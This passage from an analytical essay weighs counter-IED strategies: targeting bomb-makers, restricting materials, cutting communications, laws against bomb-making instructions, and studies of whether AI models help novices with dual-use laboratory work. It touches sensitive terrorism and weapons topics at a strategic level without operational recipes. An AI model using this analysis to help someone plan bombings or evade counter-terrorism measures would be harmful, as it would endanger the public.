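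The number of bombings doesn't measure how well the bombs were made or used. *Killing Range* (Gill, Horgan and colleagues, 2013) instead compared the deaths caused by each IRA brigade's bombs. Killing IRA members significantly reduced total deaths from a brigade's bombs, but it also made the brigade less likely to go a whole year without killing a civilian with a bomb. Killing uninvolved Catholics in a brigade's county increased both total and civilian deaths.

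Together, the two studies suggest that losing members did not stop the IRA from bombing but did make its bombs less deadly overall. Byman's table suggests the same for Hamas. The finding on civilians also suggests that skill mattered. The IRA had political reasons to avoid killing civilians, and the brigades with more technical expertise were better at it. A brigade that lost experienced people would probably kill fewer of the soldiers and officials it targeted and more bystanders by mistake.

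But neither study separates bomb-makers from other members. Most of the IRA members whom the security forces killed had other roles. A brigade that has just lost several members may also choose easier targets, plan in a hurry or keep its best people at home, and any of these could reduce deaths even if the same people built the bombs. Security forces also tend to act where a brigade has recently been most dangerous, and a brigade's most violent year is often followed by a quieter one whatever the security forces do.

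### Rivolo's secret study

The most striking evidence against targeting individuals comes from a study that remains secret. In 2007 Rex Rivolo, an analyst with a Pentagon think tank, joined an intelligence cell at the headquarters of General Ray Odierno, the operational commander in Iraq. According to Andrew Cockburn's article in The Nation, *‘Targeted Killings’ Are a Drug Dealer’s Best Friend*, Rivolo listed 200 high-value individuals whom American forces had killed or captured between June and October of that year, then counted attacks near each one's base of operation over the following 30 days. Attacks rose by 40 percent within three kilometres of the base and by 20 percent within five. He told Odierno that the strategy was counterproductive.

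Cockburn explains that successors took over at once and were almost always younger, more aggressive and eager to prove themselves. Rivolo had found a similar effect in the 1990s drug war, when the price of cocaine in America fell after the Colombian cartels lost their leaders. He concluded that breaking up a few large cartels had created many competing suppliers.

The rise is more surprising because IED attacks across Iraq were falling during those months. But it may have other explanations. American and Iraqi forces were pushing into areas they had previously ignored, so insurgents near a raid may have had more soldiers to attack. The 200 cases were also a selection, since Long War Journal had already counted 382 high-value targets by August, and Cockburn's account does not explain how Rivolo chose them.

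The last explanation is that some attacks moved. If half of the attacks within five kilometres had previously taken place inside the three-kilometre circle, a 40 percent rise inside it would account for the whole 20 percent rise within five kilometres, and the outer ring would show no change. If more than half had been inside the circle, attacks in the outer ring must have fallen. A successor who wanted revenge near the scene of the killing could produce this pattern without many more bombs.

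Nobody outside the government can check these possibilities, because the public knows the study only through Cockburn. His accounts give the same 40 percent figure but differ on the cases studied. In 2015 he described 200 people killed or captured. In *No More Mr. Nice Iranian Guy*, Cockburn (2026) says that he has the study and that it covered "several hundred killings". The difference matters because capture and killing may have different effects, as Kaplan's findings on arrests suggest.

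Even if Rivolo was right, his result is weak evidence about how quickly insurgents could replace a bomb-maker. He studied local leaders, and although some may have known how to build bombs, most probably did not. He also counted attacks, not the people they killed. His result shows that insurgents could replace local commanders quickly during a war in which they had many willing fighters.

### What studies of leaders have found

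Larger studies of removing leaders disagree. Patrick Johnston, a political scientist at RAND, examined 90 campaigns against insurgents between 1975 and 2003 and summarised his findings in the Belfer Center's *The Effectiveness of Leadership Decapitation in Combating Insurgencies* (2012). He found 118 attempts to kill or capture a top leader, of which 46 succeeded. He compared these with the 72 failures, reasoning that chance often decides whether an attempt succeeds. Removing a leader raised the chance that a campaign would end within the following year by about 25 percent. Governments were almost 33 percent more likely to win in years when they removed a leader than in years when they tried and failed. Insurgents who lost their leader also tended to carry out fewer attacks and kill fewer people.

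Jenna Jordan (not the Jordan who studied jihadist incidents in Europe) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion in her book *Leadership Decapitation*. According to Tankel's *No Silver Bullets*, she studied more than 1,000 removals of leaders or senior figures from 180 groups, along with case studies of Hamas, al-Qaeda and Peru's Shining Path. She argues that a group is more likely to survive if it has a bureaucracy, popular support and an ideology that does not depend on one person.

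Johnston's and Jordan's findings conflict less than their conclusions do. Johnston asks whether a government does better after removing a leader than it would have if the leader had escaped, while Jordan asks which groups survive. Removing a leader could noticeably improve a government's chances even if most groups kept fighting. Johnston also counted only the most powerful figures, while Jordan included people lower down, whose loss should matter less.

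Both depend on records of attacks that may be badly incomplete. Craig Whiteside, a specialist on Islamic State who reviewed the book alongside Tankel, notes that it credits al-Qaeda in Iraq with five attacks in 2006. He has collected 1,104 statements the group issued that year, over 90 percent of which claimed at least one attack. He still agrees with Jordan and thinks better data would have strengthened her case. He thinks Zarqawi's death helped the group because an Iraqi administrator replaced a divisive foreigner, and the group then set up formal rules for succession. Such rules cannot replace a bomb-maker's skills, because they only determine who fills a vacant post.

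A third study used Johnston's approach and got the opposite result. Anouk Rigterink examined American drone strikes in Pakistan's tribal areas between 2004 and 2015, 137 of which targeted a particular leader. Martin writes in a summary for the American Political Science Association that accounts of the strikes suggested hits and misses were essentially random. Rigterink compared what groups did after a hit with what they did after a miss, and found that a hit led to 50 to 70 percent more attacks over the next three months.

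She attributes the increase mostly to leaders losing control of followers they had restrained before the drone strikes. Many of the additional attacks hit civilian and private targets, which leaders usually prefer to avoid, and the increase was greatest in centralised groups. Some groups also split or fought among themselves.

### Why a maker is not a leader

Rigterink's explanation does not apply to a maker who has no authority over anyone. After his death, the commander can still decide whether and whom to attack, but the group has one fewer person who can build a device. The death could still cause a wave of revenge attacks, as Ayyash's did, but most makers are much less well known. A study that finds more attacks after a leader's death and one that finds fewer, or less deadly, bombings after a maker's death could therefore both be correct.

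Applying Johnston's findings to bomb-makers would be just as risky. A group usually has one top leader, and losing him can set off a struggle over strategy or money. But it may have dozens of makers. If it has twenty of equal ability, each death reduces its bomb-making capacity by about 5 percent until someone takes over the work. The loss is much larger in a group that relies on one workshop, and close to 100 percent in a small cell with a single maker.

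Tecott (2016), in *Targeted Killing*, admits that nobody knows how long a group takes to replace a bomb-maker. She writes that it might take a week, a month or a year, or the group might never find anyone and have to change its tactics. A clever group might have a trainee ready. The range is wide because groups differ in how they train successors and researchers have seldom recorded who the makers were.

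*Targeted Killings and Compellence* argues that researchers' failure to account properly for the timing of attacks may partly explain the mixed results. Timing matters especially when the target is a bomb-maker, because revenge can come within days, while a shortage of bombs appears only after the group has used up the ones he left behind. A study that stops after 30 days would include the revenge attacks but not the shortage.

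Researchers could isolate the effect of losing a bomb-maker by applying Rigterink's design to strikes and raids aimed only at makers. They would compare groups whose maker died or went to prison with groups whose maker narrowly escaped. This would avoid much of the confounding in the Iraqi evidence, because the state would have similar informants and troops nearby in both cases. But a narrow escape may also drive a maker into hiding, so the comparison would tend to understate the hunt's full effect.

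Researchers would also need to know how many other makers the group had, and to follow it for at least a year. Besides counting attacks, they would have to record how many devices the group planted, what share worked and how many people each one killed. A second comparison, with groups that lost a commander of similar standing, would help separate the effect of lost skill from the effects of revenge and general disruption.

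The main obstacle is the number of cases needed. Suppose losing a maker raised the share of bombs that fail from 45 to 60 percent, a serious setback for most groups. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual standard of statistical significance, researchers would need records of about 170 devices launched after successful removals and another 170 launched after narrow escapes. They would need more if one maker's devices tend to fail together. Military archives from Iraq and Afghanistan probably cover enough explosions, but the records are of little use unless someone can link each device to its maker and find out what happened to him.

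## Whether losing people or losing materials hurts a group more

Even if hunting bomb-makers weakens a group, cutting off its materials might weaken it more. The fifth premise is that it would not, because materials are easier to replace than bomb-makers.

### What makes an input the bottleneck

A bottleneck is the input whose shortage sets the limit on output, so that more of any other input adds nothing. For a group that makes bombs, this gives a simple formula:

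*W* = *s* × min(*D*, *M* × *b*)

The group builds the smaller of *D*, the number of devices its materials allow, and *M* × *b*, where *M* is the number of makers and *b* is the number of devices each maker can build in a month. *s* is the share of devices that work, and *W* is the number of working devices per month.

Take an invented group of ten makers who can each build eight devices a month, or 80 between them.

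| Materials available | Devices built | After halving materials | After halving makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough for 200 devices | 80 | 80 | 40 |
| Enough for 60 devices | 60 | 30 | 40 |

In the first case the makers are the bottleneck, and materials would have to fall by more than 60 percent before the group built fewer devices. In the second case materials are the bottleneck. Losing two makers would change nothing, because the other eight could still build 64 devices. Losing five would reduce output, because the makers would become the bottleneck. A small loss of the more plentiful input may therefore have no visible effect, even though a larger one would.

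Makers also affect the share of devices that work. Suppose the second group loses its two best makers, and the share falls from 55 to 45 percent. It still builds 60 devices, but only 27 work instead of 33. Gill and colleagues found that technical expertise helped IRA brigades kill more of their intended targets, which gives some support for this kind of effect. Materials can also affect the share if a group has to use a substitute that fails more often.

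How long any of these losses last depends on how quickly the group replaces them. Suppose a group loses 20 percent of its makers each month. If it gains 15 percent a month, the number of makers halves in about 13 months, but if it gains 25 percent, the number doubles in a little over 14 months.

A group can replace lost materials with one delivery, while a new maker may need months of practice. This is the best reason to believe the fifth premise, but it assumes that someone will sell the materials and that a delivery route is open.

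### What the price of a bomb reveals

Shell's $265 device cost about one two-thousandth as much as the $525,000 vehicle it could disable. Most devices did no such damage, so this comparison overstates the insurgents' advantage. But even when they needed twenty attacks to cause one casualty in Iraq, they spent about $5,300 on devices per casualty, or 1 percent of the price of the vehicle. If controls had made the devices ten times as expensive, each would still have cost only $2,650. At these prices, making materials more expensive does little to limit bombs, so a state has to make the materials unavailable.

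Shell found that the price of a device was falling, whereas a real shortage of materials should have raised it. If American raids had created a serious shortage of skilled makers, the price would presumably have risen too, because commanders would have had to pay more for their work. The falling price is therefore evidence against both kinds of shortage, but it is weak evidence because Shell does not break the price down, and a maker who works out of conviction or fear may never ask for more money.

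American troops had more success at finding bombs after insurgents had planted them. The share they found and cleared rose from 40 percent early in the wars to 60 percent by the end of 2011, so the share they missed fell by a third. This lowers *s* in the formula and cuts the number of working devices by a third, whether makers or materials are the bottleneck. Removing a third of the makers or a third of the materials does as much only if the input removed is the bottleneck. The insurgents could make up for the loss by planting 50 percent more devices, but only if they had both makers and materials to spare.

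### When groups switch materials

For years the main material in Afghan bombs was an ordinary agricultural product from two factories in Pakistan. Barbero (2012), then director of JIEDDO, told the US Senate in *Statement By Lieutenant General Michael D. Barbero* that the factories could make 870,000 tons a year and that insurgents had used an estimated 200 tons in that year's bombs. Even if controls had kept 99.9 percent of the factories' full-capacity output away from insurgents, the remaining 870 tons would have been more than four times what they used.

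Over about a year, coalition forces seized 341 tons of the same product in Afghanistan, more than the insurgents used. If all of it was on its way to bomb-makers, the coalition stopped more than 60 percent of the supply. Yet Barbero counted nearly 14,500 IED incidents in 2012, only 8 percent fewer than the year before. Either the insurgents had far more material than they needed, or smugglers sent extra to cover the losses. Barbero judged that government and industry had so far had minimal effect on the flow.

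Insurgents were also changing materials. Barbero's percentages imply that the restricted product was the main charge in about 60 percent of devices used against the coalition in late 2012. In a year, a second material had risen from 13 to 23 percent of the devices that analysts examined, although Afghanistan had banned its import too. By June 2013, according to JIEDDO figures in The Washington Times (2013), the restricted product had fallen to about 38 percent of all devices and the second material had risen to 36 percent. The gap had almost closed, although these counts may cover slightly different sets of devices.

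The restrictions may not fully explain the switch, because Barbero also reported that insurgents considered the second material more effective. The switch doesn't seem to have hurt them much. Trebbi (2019), in *Quantitative Approaches to Violence, Small Wars, and Insurgencies*, estimates that the chance of a device causing injury or damage stayed at about 23 percent from 2006 to 2014.

Nobody properly measured the effect of the controls. In May 2012 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that the State Department was not tracking the results of key American-backed efforts against IEDs in Pakistan. Two months later, officials interviewed by GAO said their difficulties included the availability of substitutes and smuggling from Afghanistan's other neighbours. Because of these, even sealing Pakistan's border completely would not have cut off the supply.

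When the authorities in Northern Ireland restricted individual materials in response to particular circumstances, the IRA changed its tactics and kept up the amount of damage it caused, according to *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks* (2018), a report by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. The report therefore recommends controls that cover many materials at once. Kenney gave a parallel from the Colombian drug trade at a National Academies workshop on the weak points of bomb-making organisations. He thought controls on chemicals disrupted traffickers only briefly, because they had so many alternatives (*Finding the Weak Links (Workshop 1)*).

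But switching materials takes skill. The IRA had an Engineering department for this, while a beginner who has memorised one set of instructions has no such help. The National Academies say more research is needed on how much expertise it takes to get round a control. If it takes a lot, the fifth premise is true mainly of groups that already have good makers, since the makers are the ones who can replace the materials. That would support the argument's conclusion, because a group that lost its experts would also lose its best defence against a shortage. It would also mean that restricting materials works well against the groups with the least skill.

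### When supplies did run short

Myanmar's armed resistance recently ran short of supplies. After the military coup of 2021, new pro-democracy militias fought alongside much older ethnic minority armies. In late 2023 an alliance of three of those armies launched an offensive that drove the military out of large parts of the north. China at first supported the offensive. It later cut off arms and ammunition to the militias and pressed them to stop fighting, according to the Associated Press's *Myanmar army shifts to offense as resistance weakens in bloody civil war* (2026). Two of the three armies accepted ceasefires in 2025. By spring 2026 the military had regained the initiative, and supply problems were weakening some of the groups still fighting.

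A shortage of arms was only one of the causes. War on the Rocks' *Misreading Myanmar's War* (2026) also cites divisions in the coalition and China's intervention, and notes that the military had conscripted tens of thousands of men and bought better drones. The ceasefires took away both skilled allies and supplies. The Straits Times' *Myanmar's pro-democracy revolution weakens five years on* (2026) reports that without these allies the pro-democracy militias lacked "expertise, weapons and ammunition". One decision in Beijing caused both losses, so the case cannot show which mattered more.

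Myanmar's generals evidently believe in cutting supplies. In August 2026 their new commander-in-chief went to Bangkok to ask for a crackdown on arms smuggling across the Thai border, according to Burma News International's *Myanmar Military Chief Urges Thailand to Sever Border Arms Flow to Resistance* (2026). But the request concerned weapons in general, and a group that can no longer get rifle ammunition may make more bombs.

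Sri Lanka's government makes a stronger claim about its war with the Tamil Tigers, which ended in 2009. The Tigers stored weapons on ships at sea and brought them ashore on trawlers and other boats, according to GlobalSecurity's page *Sri Lanka Navy*. U.S. Naval Institute's *Maritime Security* quotes the country's defence secretary as saying that the navy had destroyed eight of these ships and left the Tigers severely short of arms for the last battle. He had an obvious interest in saying so. The navy was also beating the Tigers' own boats at the time. Small Wars Journal (2025) reports that sea battles off the north-east coast peaked in 2006 and fell to eleven in 2007, and credits the navy's new fast boats for the decline.

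These two wars differed from Afghanistan in where the supplies came from. The Tigers relied heavily on a handful of ships, and the militias on China's border on one powerful neighbour. Afghan insurgents needed a tiny fraction of a product that farmers bought by the ton. Improvised weapons are usually made from ordinary commercial goods, which are harder to cut off than manufactured arms. The fifth premise is therefore more plausible for bombs than for weapons in general, except where a state can police ordinary commerce closely. Barbero told the Senate that controls were already working in some other countries, but he did not name them or give figures.

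### Popular support as a limit on both

Supporters of the third view think the choice between people and materials is a distraction, because a group gets both from the population around it. Sympathetic families supply apprentices and hiding places, and drivers and shopkeepers help move materials. Residents also decide whether to tell a patrol about a bomb on their street. On this view, every quantity in the formula depends on popular support.

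The invented group has ten makers and materials for 60 devices a month, of which 55 percent, or 33, work. Losing a fifth of its makers does not change the number of working devices, while losing a fifth of its materials lowers it to 26. But if the population turns against the group, and this cuts the makers, their individual output, the materials and the share of devices that work by a fifth each, the number falls to 21. The four losses together reduce output more than any one of them would alone, and the state does not have to know which input is the bottleneck.

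Iraq is the best evidence for this view. Shell notes that IED casualties there dropped sharply before the number of coalition troops did, so the insurgents were not simply running out of targets. At the National Academies workshop, however, Brian Shellum of JIEDDO credited both better detection and a change in popular attitudes. The surge and the raids on bomb-makers may also account for part of the fall.

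Shell puts the turning point in Afghanistan in 2013, but this case is much weaker evidence because Afghan soldiers had taken over the dangerous work. By his account, overall attacks stayed high after 2012 and varied more with the seasons than from year to year. If the population had turned against the insurgents and deprived them of bomb-makers and materials, attacks on Afghan forces should have fallen too.

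At the same workshop, Louise Richardson, then at Harvard, said that about 300 IRA members had held off 30,000 of the world's best troops. She concluded that politics comes first. Her account suggests why a hundred soldiers for every member were not enough to find the bomb-makers. Early in the conflict the British interned people on anonymous tips, some of them planted by the IRA, and the arrests of innocent people reduced public support for the army.

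Restricting materials can do similar damage. AgWeb's *The War On Terror* reports that three years after Pakistan banned the agricultural product, farmers in the borderlands desperately needed it. A farmer who loses part of his harvest to a counter-IED policy has a new reason to help the insurgents, so a ban could leave a group with fewer materials but more recruits. Participants in the National Academies workshop warned of such second-order effects and asked whether tacit community support should count as a resource.

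Support is probably not the whole explanation. People often side with whoever seems likely to win, so a group may lose support because it is already losing the war. Safe territory is not enough either. In Myanmar, the resistance still held substantial territory in 2026 but was short of weapons. A young commander told The Straits Times that "we lost in politics", but he meant mainly pressure from China, not the loss of the villages around him.

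The third view also conflicts less with the other two than it first appears to. Support affects how many makers and how much material a group can get, but one of those two will still be scarcer at any given time. The third view does challenge the advice that usually follows from the argument from skill. If hunting makers angers the people who hide them, a state may do better to win over the informants first, even when a shortage of makers is what limits the group.

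### Lone attackers, small cells and insurgencies

A lone attacker has no colleagues to lose, and usually nobody knows he is a maker until he starts. A lack of skill can hold him back, but the state can do little to keep him unskilled beyond limiting what he can learn. He is more vulnerable when he gets his materials. He needs so little that a shortage is hard to create, but he has no smugglers or front companies, so he has to buy things himself, and a suspicious purchase can lead the police to him.

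Since 2013, the European Union has restricted public sales of chemicals that can be used to make explosives. Most member states were complying by January 2017. According to the European Parliament's summary of the results, the rules reduced the amount of these chemicals on the market and made suspicious incidents easier to investigate. Governments also received more reports of suspicious purchases and thefts. Such reports can expose a plot before anyone builds a bomb, even if the rules never create a real shortage.

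Attacks continued nonetheless. A later proposal on IPEX, a database that EU parliaments share, lists attacks with homemade explosives in Paris in 2015, Brussels in 2016 and twice in Britain in 2017. The European Commission has since added Lyon in 2019. The proposal also lists Madrid in 2004 and London in 2005, which were attacked before the rules existed. More importantly, a list of attacks cannot show how many people gave up or were caught while buying materials. The National Academies call the European evidence preliminary. They also point out that someone who cannot make a bomb can still use a knife, a gun or a vehicle.

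A small cell's worst loss is often its bomb-maker. It usually has only one, and it needs so little material that most controls don't create a shortage. But this depends on how cells work, and experts at the National Academies workshop disagreed about that. Some described a hierarchy with a leader, middlemen and specialists, which may stop functioning without a key person. Others thought cells organise themselves and break up after one attack or a short series, so losing any one member matters little.

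The second model, with some added assumptions, reproduces the pattern of casualties across many insurgencies. This supports the model, although quite different structures could produce the same pattern. The model also assumes that a new cell can find whatever people it needs. If only one man in a city can build a working device, his arrest will stop all the cells there from making bombs, however freely they form and dissolve around him.

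An insurgency that holds territory can train makers more easily and put them in charge of workshops, as Islamic State did. Suppose each of the ten hypothetical makers supervises enough helpers to produce 80 devices a month instead of eight. Together they could build 800, but the group would still have materials for only 200, so materials would now limit output. Losing half the makers would not reduce output, while losing half the materials would halve it.

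Whether a state can exploit that depends more on geography and trade than on the group. A territory with one friendly neighbour may lose its supplies in a single negotiation, while one with long, open borders and an ordinary farm economy may never run short. In the second case, the group's enemies may have to rely on finding planted bombs.

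## Whether bomb-making knowledge can be kept from spreading

A state that cannot deplete a group's bomb-makers or materials might still stop new people from learning the craft. It can remove texts, cut communication, watch the people who try to learn, or keep machines from teaching them. These measures affect different kinds of knowledge and can interfere with each other. Removing texts does not stop a bomb-maker from teaching an apprentice in person, and a state that cuts off phone service can no longer listen to calls.

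### Laws against instructions

Someone posted instructions for a similar bomb online within hours of the Oklahoma City bombing in April 1995, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003). That June the Senate voted to ban teaching people to make explosives if the teacher intended or knew that the knowledge would be used in a crime. House and Senate negotiators dropped the ban from the final bill and asked the Attorney General for a study instead.

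In *Availability of Bombmaking Information* (1997), the US Department of Justice concluded that bomb-making instructions were easy to find online and elsewhere, that criminals had used them and would do so again, and that existing law covered only part of the problem. It also thought Congress could fill the gap without violating the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Under the Supreme Court's Brandenburg decision, the government can punish someone for advocating a crime only if they mean to incite it and are likely to succeed almost at once. The department distinguished between publishing information to the world and giving it to someone as an accomplice to a crime.

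Congress finally passed the ban in 1999. Britain and the European Union have chosen different targets.

| Law | Whom it acts on | What the authorities must show |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 18 U.S.C. 842(p) | The teacher or distributor | He intended the information for a violent federal crime, or knew that the person receiving it did |
| United Kingdom, section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 | The reader or owner | He collected, kept or viewed information likely to be useful to a terrorist; a reasonable excuse is a defence |
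| European Union, regulation on terrorist content online | The company hosting the text | The material counts as terrorist content, which includes instructions for making explosives for terrorist purposes; the company then has an hour to remove it |

The American law carries up to 20 years in prison, but most texts remain in circulation. Someone who publishes a manual for curious readers commits no offence under it unless he intends a violent crime, and the readers commit none. Under Britain's Section 58, prosecutors do not have to prove that the reader planned an attack, so the police can arrest somebody long before he has built anything. This makes the law as much a tool for dealing with suspects as for suppressing texts.

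Nobody appears to have measured whether any of these laws made bombings rarer or devices less reliable. Convictions and removed pages are easy to count, but they mainly measure enforcement activity. The people most easily deterred from reading a manual may also be the least likely to build a bomb.

Removing every copy of a text is very hard. Suppose 1,000 copies of a manual exist and the authorities have a 99 percent chance of removing each one. On average, ten will survive, and the chance that none does is roughly 1 in 23,000. A determined reader needs only one, though he has to find it and tell it apart from the many unreliable texts that Ramsay describes. Removal can slow people down and perhaps deter the impatient, but it is unlikely to eliminate the knowledge.

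The spread of bomb-making texts may not matter much if they are a poor way to learn. Ramsay found little sign that the Internet had made terrorism worse. *The Internet Does Not Increase Terrorism* (Bailey, 2014) summarises the work of the political scientist David Benson, who reached a similar conclusion about attacks across borders. Benson attributes most of the decline in al-Qaeda's deadliness after 2001 to the loss of its safe havens in Sudan and Afghanistan, where recruits could train in person. Bailey adds that five countries accounted for 82 percent of terrorism deaths in 2013, and that Internet use there ranged from 6 percent of people in Afghanistan to 38 percent in Nigeria.

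These comparisons are suggestive, but most of the five countries were at war, and bomb-makers may have been among the few people who were online. Benson also leaves out attackers who strike in their own countries without a group. They have nobody to train them, so they probably depend on texts more than other attackers do.

### Mobile phones and bombs in Iraq

Cutting off communications can keep a learner from reaching a distant teacher or a manual, but it also keeps neighbours who know where a bomb-maker lives from telling the soldiers looking for him. Iraq's mobile network covered less than a tenth of the population at the beginning of 2004 and then grew quickly, so researchers could test which effect was larger.

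In *Is the Phone Mightier Than the Sword?*, Shapiro and Weidmann (2015) matched the opening dates and locations of phone towers with almost 169,000 insurgent attacks between 2004 and 2009. They compared towers that brought coverage to new areas with towers that only added capacity where phones already worked. Attacks fell only around the towers that brought new coverage, by about 40 percent of the average level in such areas, and the drop was clearest for IED attacks. If the phone company had just been choosing places that were about to become calmer, attacks should have fallen around both kinds of tower. The effect was smaller across whole districts, where about two extra towers in one month were followed by 10 percent fewer attacks the next, and it faded after roughly two months.

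Phones could have helped the coalition in two ways. Intercepted calls can lead soldiers to senior insurgents, who may be anywhere in a district. Residents can also send in tips without their neighbours seeing them talk to a soldier. Shapiro and Weidmann think the tips mattered more, because attacks decreased near new phone towers, and most of all in Sunni districts, where informing in person was probably the most dangerous.

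One of their results fits this account less well. If residents were telling troops where bombs lay, the troops should have cleared a larger share of them, but that share did not clearly change. The tips may instead have led troops to hidden stores of bombs or to the people who made and planted them, which would reduce the number of attempts without necessarily changing the share cleared.

Insurgents in Iraq mostly spared the phone network and even threatened companies that were slow to extend it, while the Taliban in Afghanistan ordered towers shut down at night and attacked some of them. In *Coordination and security*, Shapiro and Siegel attribute such differences to two competing effects of phones, which help insurgents coordinate but also help civilians inform on them.

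Which effect is larger probably depends on whether the state can act on tips. In Africa, Pierskalla and Hollenbach found that new cellphone coverage was followed by slightly more conflict. Shapiro and Weidmann suggest that many African governments lacked the means to act on tips. They also point out that reporters may hear about more violence where people have phones, which would produce the same pattern even if phones had no effect on violence.

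### What happens when governments shut networks down

Syria's government repeatedly cut Internet access during the civil war. In *Pulling the plug*, Gohdes (2015) found that government forces killed significantly more people during blackouts, especially where they were fighting armed groups. She argues that the army cut connections to keep its opponents from coordinating while it attacked. She also tested whether the government used blackouts to hide killings from the outside world and found no support for this.

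But the government could also no longer read people's messages, so it apparently knew less about whom to look for. *Repression Technology* (Gohdes 2020) separated the killing of chosen individuals from indiscriminate violence and found that targeted killing was more common where people could get online. Gohdes (2014) had estimated that one in four killings was targeted in provinces with full internet access, compared with less than one in ten in provinces with none.

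The type of area may explain part of this gap. Good Authority's *In dozens of countries governments rely on internet shutdowns to hide repression* reports that shutdowns were more frequent in opposition-held territory. The army might have shelled whole neighbourhoods there even with the Internet on.

These studies measured what the government did, not whether blackouts reduced attacks by its opponents. Mustafa (2022), in *Manipulating Access to Communication Technology*, used daily data from 146 countries between 2016 and 2019 and found no statistically significant relationship between national network disruptions and the number of people killed or injured by terrorists. Disruptions often come with extra police, which should have made the disruptions look more effective than they were.

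Her estimate is imprecise, though. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1.4 fewer deaths per country per day to 4.9 more, so a useful reduction remains possible. Most of the disruptions also blocked only particular services. Yemen, for example, banned Skype for all four years. In earlier work on Pakistan, Mustafa found that attacks fell on days when the government shut down mobile phones and rose the day after, which suggests that some attackers waited.

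None of this research measured learning. A shutdown of a few days can delay people who already have a bomb, but it hardly interrupts an apprenticeship that takes months. A permanent shutdown might interrupt one, but it would also end the tips.

Suppose a group trains 12 bomb-makers a month and loses 15, ten of them because of phone tips, so it shrinks by three a month. If the state cuts the phone network, and this halves the number of new makers but ends the tips, the group gains six makers a month and loses five, so it starts to grow. The cut would leave the state better off only if it stopped more than ten of the 12 from learning, which is unlikely if most of them learn face to face.

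### Watching people who want to learn

Surveillance requires the state to leave at least some texts and networks in place. Beginners are the easiest people to watch because they have to look for instructions, ask questions and find someone who can help. The authorities discovered half of the plots in START's data at the talking stage. Benson similarly argues that people are less anonymous on the Internet than they think. An experienced maker who teaches his cousin at home leaves much less for the authorities to notice, so surveillance is better at slowing recruitment than at finding the makers a group already has.

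The main difficulty is that most people who read about explosives are harmless. If 100 out of a million readers wanted to build a bomb, a system that flagged 99 percent of them and only 1 percent of everyone else would flag 99 would-be bombers and almost 10,000 other people. The police would have to investigate about a hundred people to find each would-be bomber. If they arrested people on this evidence alone, they could lose the public's cooperation, as the British did with internment in Northern Ireland. They could then lose the kind of tips that seem to have mattered so much in Iraq.

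### AI systems as teachers

Unlike a manual, a chatbot can answer a beginner's questions at any hour, so it might supply much of the relational tacit knowledge that a manual's author never wrote down. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) describes one attempt to extract such knowledge. The researchers used AI models to put into words what expert tutors do, then gave the resulting guidelines to novice tutors, who replied in writing to students' mistakes. But tutoring by text consists almost entirely of words, so it is a much easier case than a craft that people learn with their hands.

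Most research on dangerous skills concerns biology, where how much AI helps beginners depends heavily on whether they are tested on a screen or at a laboratory bench. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI models answered over 17 percent of questions correctly, against about 5 percent for novices with only the Internet. That is about three and a half times as accurate; the paper gives a figure of 4.16, which appears to be a ratio of odds. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting that laboratory workers learn from experience, novices averaged 28 percent with AI and 5 percent without.

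*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether help from AI carries over to physical work. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that model the steps of making a virus. A randomly chosen half could use the leading AI models of the time as well as the Internet, while the others had only the Internet. Everyone had a fully equipped laboratory and unlimited attempts, but nobody taught them the techniques.

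Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The difference is far too small to distinguish from chance, and so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have had only about a one in three chance of detecting it.

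The partial results favour AI somewhat. People who had it were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored. Of those with AI, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent of those without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. They also succeeded about six days sooner. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

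Other evidence supports this. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares studies of whether AI helps people with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The table lists the hands-on biology trials from that comparison alongside the screen-based study.

| Study | Setting | Participants | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Laboratory | 8 | No evidence of a benefit |
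| Pilot trial, 2025 | Laboratory | 10 | Trend in favour of AI, but too few people to tell |
| Hong and colleagues | Laboratory | 153 | No significant gain in completed work; more progress along the way |
| *LLM Novice Uplift* | Screen | 57 | Accuracy rose from about 5 to over 17 percent |

AI systems show a similar gap when they do practical work. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) reports that, in tests of an AI laboratory assistant that operated a microscope, answering questions about the field well did not reliably lead to competent laboratory work.

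### What the laboratory trial implies for tacit knowledge

The trial offers some evidence that text cannot carry tacit knowledge, but does not prove it. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show what a careful technique or a healthy dish of cells looks like. People who used AI more did not do better. They came to think less of its help over the weeks, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

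Other results count against that reading. More than half of the people without AI learned to grow cells, evidently from videos, written sources and practice, though researchers had expected the task to be hard without a mentor. In one of the tasks that few people finished, the AI models often gave wrong answers about which ingredients to use. This is a gap in explicit knowledge, which better models could fill even if tacit knowledge remained hard to pass on.

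Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst case. The study's models dated from mid-2025, and those available a year later were considerably stronger. The participants were mostly undergraduates with only four hours of training in how to use AI, and 40 percent of those with access to AI never showed it a picture of their work. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that the outcome of such trials depends on who takes part and what resources they have.

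The trial also concerned a different craft, and AI help might matter more or less for bombs than it did there. Simple bombs take much less work than a virus, so a modest amount of help might be enough. But the participants in the trial had free materials, safe working conditions and as many attempts as they wanted. A bomb-maker has none of these, and bad advice could kill him. Even scientists with nothing to hide worry about errors, which were the reason they gave most often in *Beyond the Desk* (2026) for keeping AI out of their physical work. One researcher, who had spent months training a rat for an experiment, explained that a single AI error during surgery could waste all of that work.

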